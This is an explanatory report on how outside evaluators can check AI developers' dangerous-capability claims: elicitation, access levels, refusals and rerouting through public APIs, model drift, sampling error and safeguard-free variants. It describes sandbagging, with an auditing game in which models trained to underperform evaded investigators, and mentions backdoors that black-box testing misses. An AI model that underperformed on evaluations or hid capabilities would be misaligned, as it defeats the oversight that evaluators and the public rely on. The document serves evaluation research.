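# What access outsiders need to check dangerous capability claims about AI models

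## What it means to check a dangerous capability claim from outside

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. The companies that develop the most capable models run these evaluations before release and publish the results in model reports or system cards. Under several developers' safety policies, a model found to have crossed a capability threshold must have stronger protections, while one found not to have crossed it can be released with lighter ones.

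Most people who depend on these findings cannot examine the model themselves. External evaluators do this instead. They are people or bodies outside the developer, such as government institutes, non-profit laboratories and academics, who test the developer's model. An external evaluator who re-tests a claim the developer has already published is a reproducer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

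### From a threat to a verdict

Each published claim rests on a series of choices. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets these out for cyberattacks. The first is the threat, defined by an actor, a kind of attack and a target. In the paper's example, a technically minded person without security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can run that attack as an experiment, so the developer chooses proxy tasks that are feasible to run and on which performance should track performance in the real attack. For cyberattacks these are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Software can grade them by checking whether the solver found the string.

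The next choice is which model variant to test. Refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, system prompts and monitoring all limit what users can get from a released product, so testing the product measures these safeguards as well as the model's underlying ability. To measure the ability alone, developers use a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. They then add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

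The last step before scoring is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Goemans and colleagues describe thorough elicitation as a loop in which evaluators adjust the prompts, tools and scaffold, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), and study its failures. They stop only when they expect no known technique to bring a large gain. A test needs less elicitation if the threat is a lone amateur than if it is an intelligence service, which would get more out of the model. The developer then compares the score with a threshold. Ideally, the threshold comes from experiments that measure how well non-experts and trained apprentices do the same tasks with only internet search.

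A reader can judge the verdict only if the report discloses these choices, and reports often omit them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They ask developers to state, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, so a fully documented test can still be a poor one.

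A dangerous capability claim can be a "can" claim, that a model has a capability, or a "cannot" claim, that it lacks one or stays below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, contains both. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic had already described the same judgment about the preceding model, Mythos 5, as much less clear than for earlier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first defend their releases with "cannot" claims, but that as capabilities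 grew they would have to argue instead that the capability exists but will not cause unacceptable harm.

That later argument depends on the safeguards, and it needs its own evidence. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should report results from both before and after safeguards are added. It rejects the view that a developer needs to show only that the model lacks the ability or that the released product reliably refuses. Without the earlier results, nobody can plan for the safeguards failing, and without the later ones, nobody knows whether the safeguards will still work on the next, more capable model.

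Suppose a developer reports that its model, with safeguards off, solved 30 of 100 hard tasks. Because its threshold was 50, the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability. Like many real reports, this one omits the scaffold, the number of attempts at each task and the computing budget.

### Three ways to check a claim

An outsider could check this claim in three different ways. The simplest is to rerun the test with the same tasks, model version, scaffold and grading. This catches grading errors, lucky runs and misreporting. It requires the developer's own materials, because public versions may differ. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of a published biology benchmark into open-ended ones when it tested its o3 model, so anyone who ran the published benchmark was running a different test. A rerun also repeats the weaknesses of the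 original. If the developer gave the model too little time, someone who copies the set-up exactly will do the same and get the same invented 30. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, warns of a similar mistake in tests that read a model's internals, where "the probe reproduced" is taken to mean "the property is verified".

Testing the same claim by another method means keeping the threat and replacing the tasks or the format. Instead of an automated run, evaluators might measure how much better volunteers perform with the model's help than without it. This can help show whether the verdict depends on the developer's choice of tasks, which rerunning the same test cannot do. Goemans and colleagues list task choice among the ways their own template could fail, since commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to prefer tasks that the model does badly on. In a joint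 exercise on testing AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark affected success rates more than any other variable studied, and that most of the variables had little effect.

Trying to break the claim is more adversarial. The evaluator is not bound by the developer's set-up and looks for any set-up within the attacker's reach that gets the model over the threshold. In the invented case, a single sound demonstration of 50 solved tasks would refute the claim. A failed attempt supports the claim only to the extent that the attempt was serious. For any "cannot" claim, *Safety Cases* (2024) explicitly requires that the people who look for dangerous uses on the developer's behalf be about as good at it as the users the developer is worried about.

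A statement that outsiders "confirmed" a result therefore tells a reader very little until it is clear which of these jobs they did.

### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

The two kinds of claim differ in their logic, and the difference can be written down. Let *e* be a set-up, meaning one combination of prompts, scaffold, computing budget and extra training, and let *s*(*e*) be the share of tasks the model solves under it. Let *E* be all the set-ups within reach of the attacker in the threat, and *T* the threshold. The capability that matters is the best score anywhere in *E*:

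*C* = max *s*(*e*), over all *e* in *E*.

An evaluator measures *s* at one set-up or a handful. Sampling noise aside, *C* is at least as high as any score they get. If a score reaches *T*, the "can" claim holds. If every score stays below *T*, *C* could still be *T* or higher, so the scores don't establish the "cannot" claim that *C* is below *T*.

Test results give a lower bound on what a model can do. Treating them as an upper bound requires a further premise, that one of the test set-ups came close to the best possible. *Safety Cases* spells this premise out. Its standard argument for a "cannot" claim requires that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability in question. The argument also requires that the model will keep failing as people modify it during deployment, so every "cannot" claim is partly a forecast about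 scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

One well-documented success supports a claim that a model can do something, whatever access the evaluator had. A transcript from a public account is as good as one from the developer's own servers. The documentation should rule out a faulty grader, a solution the model had already seen in training, and a human who supplied the decisive step. If the task is a proxy, success shows that the model can do that task, but how much it shows about the threat depends on how good the proxy is. Anthropic faced this problem when its helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The test used simulated people as targets, and its scale appeared too limited at the top to measure stronger performance, so Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive.

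Both kinds of claim can be wrong. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as a dangerous capability that goes undetected, and a false positive as an overestimate of what the model can do. A false negative leads to a model being released with too little protection, while a false positive leads to needless restrictions and, if it happens often, makes the tests less credible. In the invented case, a false negative would mean that the model could have solved 50 or more of the tasks but the developer's set-up failed to show it.

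Chance alone is unlikely to explain the invented 20-point gap to the threshold, because a score of 30 on 100 independent tasks, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Weak elicitation is a more likely explanation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave the models far more room to work than published tests usually do. They raised the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), let the models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed repeated submissions. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the customary 1 million tokens to 10 million added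 11.7 percentage points on average, although the study used only 12 of the problems and the gain varied widely. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. A gain like the one on FrontierMath would close more than half of the gap on the invented tasks, even without fine-tuning.

Scores might not rise much with a larger budget. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, the larger budget added 0.3 points. In the joint agent-testing exercise, one model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. A flat curve is hard to interpret because it can reflect the limit of the model or of the scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that weak gains under their protocol do not rule out larger ones under another. A curve that is still rising where the test stops is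 easier to interpret, because its last point is certainly not the ceiling.

Generous set-ups, by contrast, can overstate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, and in half of the runs on the non-cyber benchmarks the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. When they scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission alone, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Whether the generous count overstates the danger depends on the attacker. An intruder knows at once whether a login has worked, but someone with a failed laboratory culture may never find out why. In the notation above, a score from a set-up outside *E* does not support a "can" claim about that threat.

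A low score can also come from sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. Goemans and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough. Evaluations ordinarily assume that the model is giving full effort, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) states this assumption outright. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investigators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to pick them out. In the first phase, the second team worked from transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal states. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three other models. The exercise is harsher than anything known to happen in practice, because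 the first team deliberately trained models to fool the investigators, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But it does show that investigators can miss sandbagging or suspect it wrongly, and that a developer's assurance of full effort is hard to check from outside.

### What an outsider may be allowed to see

The kind of access an external evaluator has determines how much elicitation they can do and how well they can judge the developer's. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI models and added a category for information about a model, as distinct from contact with it. Charnock and colleagues later combined contact, information and time into three access levels for dangerous capability evaluations, AL1, AL2 and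 AL3.

In the table, weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how the output would change if the weights or the input changed slightly. Log-probabilities give the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, on a logarithmic scale. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and the chain of thought is the reasoning text a model produces before its answer.

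| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read outputs | Nothing further | Not part of the category |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities, input embeddings or some activations | Nothing further | Not part of the category |
| White-box | Work with weights, activations and gradients; fine-tune | Nothing further | Not part of the category |
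| Outside-the-box | Nothing by itself | Methods, code, documentation, training data, deployment details, findings of internal evaluations | Not part of the category |
| AL1 | Query the model before release, including checkpoints and helpful-only variants; read the chain of thought; switch input and output classifiers on and off | System prompt and available tools; topics included in and excluded from the training data; the developer's assertions about its internal evaluations; the list, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
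| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on custom data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and classifier responses | All of AL1, plus tool configurations, inference settings and a detailed description of evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full activations, gradients and raw token scores, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, and full access to the classifiers | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, safety datasets and internal access rules | More than 20 business days |

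The first four rows follow Casper and colleagues, and the AL rows follow Charnock and colleagues. The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access and "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model remotely but cannot copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, which fits the practice of developers who offer it through an interface but keep the weights on their own servers. For checking a claim, de facto white-box access is as useful as full white-box access, since it permits every technique that Casper and colleagues list under white-box access except copying the weights.

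Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, but it gives evaluators more than an ordinary customer account does. Evaluators at AL1 see only the model's outputs, and queries alone leave many failures undetected, whichever variant receives them. But they can query an unreleased model in a variant without refusal training, and they can turn off its classifiers, none of which a customer can do. The same paper puts testing only the commercial product in a category below AL1, which it labels as no external access before deployment.

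The three access levels describe what a developer grants and do not measure how reliable the resulting verdict is. Brundage and colleagues have a separate four-step scale for the confidence that an audit of a whole company can support. Its steps are called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which are easy to confuse with the access levels. A developer can also grant more access in one respect than in another. It might allow fine-tuning but disclose little about its training data, or open its test records for only a week. Charnock and colleagues doubt that more access in one respect can make up for less in another, because some hidden behaviours are very hard to find through queries even with the full training dataset, and a week leaves little time to read a large body of documents. They tie the three levels to the wording of a European code of practice, though that reading is open to dispute.

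In the invented case, the developer's model scored 30 out of 100 with its safeguards off. A reproducer with AL1 access could give the same tasks to the same variant and, with some knowledge of the scaffold, could attempt a rerun. With AL2 access, the reproducer could also fine-tune the model and see whether the score rises towards 50. A reproducer with only a public account would be testing the safeguarded product instead, where a task may go unsolved either because the model refused it or because the model couldn't do it.

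## Testing through the public API

Most people who want to check a developer's claim have only a paying customer's access. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back, usually for a fee per token. The customer writes the prompts and can build a scaffold around the model. The developer controls the model version, any instructions it adds to the prompt, the classifiers that screen the traffic, and the hardware. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors of commercial models as typically working through a fixed interface, with no control over sampling or internal logging.

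Suppose the reproducer in the invented case has the developer's 100 tasks, although developers often keep test items and scaffolds private. The reproducer runs the tasks through the API and compares the result with the developer's score of 30 and the threshold of 50.

### Refused and rerouted requests

The public model refuses 60 of the 100 invented tasks. It attempts the other 40 and solves 18.

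It is tempting to report 18 out of 40, or 45%, as the model's success rate. That figure assumes that the model would do as well on the refused tasks as on the ones it attempted, and safeguards do not pick tasks at random. They stop the requests that look most dangerous, which may be the hardest in the set or only the most bluntly worded. Without the assumption, the invented data give only a range. If the model would have failed every refused task, its true rate on the set is 18%. If it would have solved them all, the rate is 78%. For *s* solved and *r* refused tasks out of *n*:

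*s*/*n* ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *r*)/*n*

Both 30 and 50 lie between 18 and 78, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The model would match the developer's score by solving 12 of the 60 refused tasks and would reach the threshold by solving 32, and the reproducer cannot tell which is nearer the truth. With 60 refusals, no result on the other 40 tasks could have settled the "cannot" claim. Solving all 40 would not have refuted it, because 40 is below the threshold of 50. Solving none would not have supported it, because the model might still have scored 60 if it had attempted the refused tasks.

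The 18 is a real floor, but the 78 is not a ceiling on the model's ability, since better elicitation might take it higher.

Rerouting is easier to miss than a refusal, which shows up in the results. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the switch appears in the "model" field of the API's response logs, and repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sends. Anthropic similarly reroutes flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and informs the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A reproducer who overlooks the switch will score the wrong model. If a weaker model had answered the 60 invented tasks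 and solved 5 of them, the reproducer would have recorded 23 out of 100, which would seem to support the developer.

Developers do not always plan to disclose the switch. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers to prompts that appeared to target the development of advanced AI models, without telling users when this happened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company changed to a visible downgrade after a day of protest. Under the original plan, anyone benchmarking the model on AI research tasks could have measured deliberately weakened answers without knowing it. The article also reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade that week.

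Safeguards also change over time and differ between accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because customers may now use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Testers therefore cannot directly compare a refusal count from June with one from September. OpenAI applies extra checks to some biology and cybersecurity requests depending on the request and the account's recent activity, so two testers who send the same prompt may get different treatment.

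### Model drift and model identity

Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a dated model name. Anyone reproducing a result should do this and record the name, but the provider may still change the serving software, the hardware, the filters or its own instructions to the model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often the models behind APIs change. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it). Each time, they asked for one token and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary between requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged a change only if the shift was very large. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected models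 whose weights are public, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check these results against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model from its output text alone. This matters because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned down to the minimum, a model normally gives the same token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie and shifts the mix of answers. The method costs about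 a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use output text alone. The paper motivates such checks with infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025, which degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

These checks are cheap enough for a reproducer to run alongside a capability test, with hourly log-probability checks costing about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's price. If the results jump during a test, the runs before and after the jump may come from different systems. The checks do not show what changed, and they compare an endpoint only with its own past.

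It is harder to check whether the endpoint serves the right model in the first place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as testing whether a provider, deliberately or not, is serving a different model from the one it advertises, such as a smaller one from the same family. Researchers in countries where developers do not sell access, or who cannot afford the official price, often buy through resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such unofficial services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three closely. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Scores for harmful output ranged from below the official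 figure to nearly twice it, so a safety test run through a reseller can err in either direction. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic and does not prove which model is running, and they do not extend the findings to the other 14 services.

Identity tests can also reject an honest provider's claim. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six existing tests against a genuine copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine legitimate configurations. Every test raised false alarms in at least one configuration, and three rejected every audit in which the provider had only switched off the model's reasoning mode. Larger samples made this worse, because they detect the harmless difference more reliably. Lu and colleagues propose listing all the configurations that the provider may use, and rejecting its claim only if none of them explains the evidence.

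For closed models, their method uses the developer's API as the reference, so it can show that a reseller's service matches the developer's, but not that the developer's API serves the model described in its system card. Output-based tests may also miss whether a model refuses, which is the difference that matters most to someone reproducing a result. One test that compares distributions of answers did worse than chance at distinguishing Qwen3.5-27B from a variant altered to stop refusing.

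### Repeated runs and sampling error

Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Some of this is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the spread. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, the chance of picking it is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, but small differences between runs remain. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process many customers' requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch slightly affect each calculation, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. A single run is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible outputs.

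If the runs are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the observed rate over *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate near 50%, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Halving that interval takes 400 runs. In the invented case, if the 40 attempted tasks were a random sample of a larger pool, the 18 successes would give an interval of roughly 30% to 60%, which contains the 50% threshold even before accounting for the refusals.

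The formula breaks down when every run fails, because an observed success rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. A more useful approach is to find the highest true success rate *p* that could still plausibly produce only failures. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For all but small *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

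| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% (too few runs for the rule) |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A 1% bound on the success rate may still not be reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who can retry and recognise success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's set-up.

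The assumption that runs are independent fails most easily. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks make 300 runs, but if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, the reproducer learns almost nothing more about such tasks in general from the second and third attempts. To bound the success rate on one task at 1%, the reproducer needs 300 attempts at that task.

Outsiders testing through the public API soon run into high costs and rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given time. When Chauvin and colleagues sent one-token requests to 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, 710 returned a valid answer, and rate limits caused many of the errors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, gives an API price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With the budget of 10 million tokens per attempt that McFadyen and colleagues used,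 one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost at least $10,000 before any discount, and 300 attempts at each would cost at least $3 million.

The rule of three also applies to the drift study. Chauvin and colleagues saw no changes in a combined 6.9 years of watching OpenAI's endpoints, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year. That upper limit is roughly half the average they measured across all providers.

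### Tests that look like misuse

An outsider checking whether a model can help with cyberattacks sends the kind of traffic that developers watch for. OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes set thresholds, and requests then return an error. If that happens halfway through a test, the tasks that never ran widen the range of possible results, just as refusals do.

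Monitoring continues after the model replies. In October 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* described a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding and flags possible harm for later review. Anthropic says the system doesn't block anything by itself, but the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. Someone trying to reproduce a result may therefore be unable to keep their test questions secret from Anthropic.

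Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers' policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in the spring of 2024. They found that developers could suspend or close researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of service, even during safety testing, and that few offered an adequate appeals process. They doubted that some developers' safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly, were strong enough to keep fear of legal trouble from deterring researchers. They recommended broader safe harbours, fast-track appeals for researchers and clearer model versions. In the longer term, they recommended an access programme run by an independent intermediary, because developers who choose their own examiners can favour research that suits them.

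Developers have since opened separate access programmes for specialists. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invites security researchers who need more permissive models to express interest in an invitation-only programme, whose members must still follow the usage policies. Anthropic has an access programme for biology. Members of these programmes can test more than ordinary customers can, but the developer still decides whom to admit.

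### Reproducing the Mythos findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because of its hacking ability. The company supported its claims with benchmark scores, a few named vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers had already patched, and thousands of others, over 99% of them undisclosed. For the undisclosed ones it published commitment hashes, digital fingerprints that can later prove it held a given document on a given date. The public could inspect only the patched examples.

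Vidoc Security, a firm that sells AI security tools, tried to find those same bugs with models anyone could buy. Its report, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, describes running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. For each file, the model first planned how to divide the code into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the code. The firm ran each model three times on each bug, and scanning cost less than $30 per file.

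| Software with the bug | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg, a media library | Partial result | Partial result |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Partial result | Partial result |

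With only three runs, the apparent gap between the two models may be partly luck. GPT-5.4's failures on OpenBSD are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Vidoc also pointed the models at files known to contain a bug, whereas Anthropic's workflow included ranking files by how promising they looked, and it did not count false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises the same objection to Anthropic's own evidence, because outsiders don't know how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable.

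Other outsiders got similar results. The security company AISLE tried small models with public weights. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that one of them, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the published OpenBSD attack in a single run, while another, Qwen3 32B, judged the same code to be robust. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had access to Mythos Preview and compared it with other leading models in the same scaffold. The other models found many of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Vidoc did not try to combine bugs into an attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on three exploit-writing benchmarks.

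The reproductions therefore support the claim that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 can find some serious bugs of the kind Anthropic showcased, and they weaken any suggestion that only Mythos can. They do not test Mythos, because Vidoc never had access to it. Without access to any model, outsiders can check that the showcased bugs exist, since anyone can read the code, but they cannot tell from the code how much human help Mythos had in finding them.

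### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. At the time, publicly known outside audits of leading models mostly relied on black-box access and a little documentation. The paper makes five objections to such audits, and some are more relevant to capability claims than others.

Auditors testing a model through its public API cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can miss failures that ordinary test sets do not reveal, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. This makes it hard to verify a claim that a model cannot do something. Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

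They also object that queries do not let auditors study the parts of a system separately, such as input and output filters. The 60 invented refusals are an example of this problem. The objection has grown stronger since 2024, because safeguards may now send a request to a different model. Auditors who cannot see the training data also have trouble ruling out that it contained the test questions, which can undermine a "can" claim as well.

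Black-box results can also mislead because they depend on the queries that auditors design. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it and leave the underlying flaw in place. The equivalent in a capability test would be a model that fails a familiar benchmark but succeeds on new tasks of the same kind.

The remaining objections are that black-box methods give unreliable explanations of a model's decisions and little help in fixing its faults. These objections matter a great deal for audits of discrimination or of automated decisions about individuals, but much less for testing whether a model can do a task.

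Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always verify an AI system's performance better than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about source code, the comparison leaves out the weights, which hold most of what a model has learned. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective ways to make these models fail.

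One argument for testing through the public API is that most people who would misuse a model have only the API as well, so the test measures what they could get. In the notation of the first section, *E* then contains only set-ups that a customer can reach with the safeguards on. Refused tasks count as failures, and the invented score is 18 out of 100. This is a sound way to measure the released product, but the developer's claim was about the model with its safeguards off. The score would also no longer apply if the safeguards failed, someone stole the weights, or the developer loosened the rules, as Anthropic did when it began to allow vulnerability discovery on Fable 5.1.

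Public API access is most useful for checking claims that a model can do something. Vidoc needed only public access to show that two models could find real bugs. But outsiders can demonstrate a capability through the API only if the safeguards let the model attempt the task, and developers set the strictest safeguards on the capabilities that worry them most. An ordinary customer of Fable 5.1 can show that it finds vulnerabilities, but has no permitted way to show that it can exploit them.

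## Testing a version without safeguards

When the public API refuses a task, a customer cannot tell whether the model could have done it. The developer can let an external evaluator find out by providing a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards off. Published reports often describe any such version as having "safeguards disabled", but these versions differ and support different conclusions.

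### The layers a developer can switch off

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests by changing the same weights that hold its other capabilities. The developer can't turn this training off, so it has to produce a separate helpful-only model. Classifiers are easier to remove because they run alongside the model, and the developer can turn them off for one evaluator and leave them on for everybody else. The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's own, and an evaluator can replace it if the developer allows this.

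Account monitoring looks at a user's behaviour over time. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers higher-risk and uses more context when monitoring high-risk users. An evaluator who sends hundreds of hacking tasks would probably look like a high-risk user, unless the developer exempts the account.

A released model with its classifiers off still has its refusal training, which alone can block many requests. On OpenAI's own set of adversarial cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. An evaluator who turns off only the classifiers may therefore still record refusals as failures. A helpful-only model should remove that problem, but its weights differ from those of the model customers use.

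A developer can choose the weights and the classifier setting independently, so it can offer four variants. Charnock and colleagues include the means to test all four in AL1, their lowest access level.

| Variant | What it measures | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, classifiers on | What a customer can get | That the product does not help users cause serious harm |
| Released model, classifiers off | What the model does when only its training restrains it | That refusal training works by itself; that the model stays within its instructions |
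| Helpful-only model, classifiers on | What the classifiers catch when the model refuses nothing | That the classifiers would hold if refusal training failed |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | What the model is able to do in the evaluator's set-up | That the model has a dangerous capability; with much more work, that it lacks one |

The helpful-only rows depend on the developer having built such a model. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusals at the same time, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out, so there may be no earlier version without refusals to share. The developer then has to make one for testing.

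### Results from before and after safeguards

The same paper, by Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, uses "mitigation" to mean safeguard. It argues for publishing both results because they lead to different decisions. Testing the model without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past the protections. Testing the released model estimates what an attacker could get through the product. Each test can come out well or badly, so there are four possible outcomes.

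| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even if the developer publishes the weights | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Release through an API may be safe; the developer should keep the weights secret and guard them against theft | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

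If a developer publishes only one result, readers can only narrow the four boxes down to two. A high refusal rate, for example, is equally consistent with a harmless model and a dangerous one, but only the dangerous one needs protection against theft.

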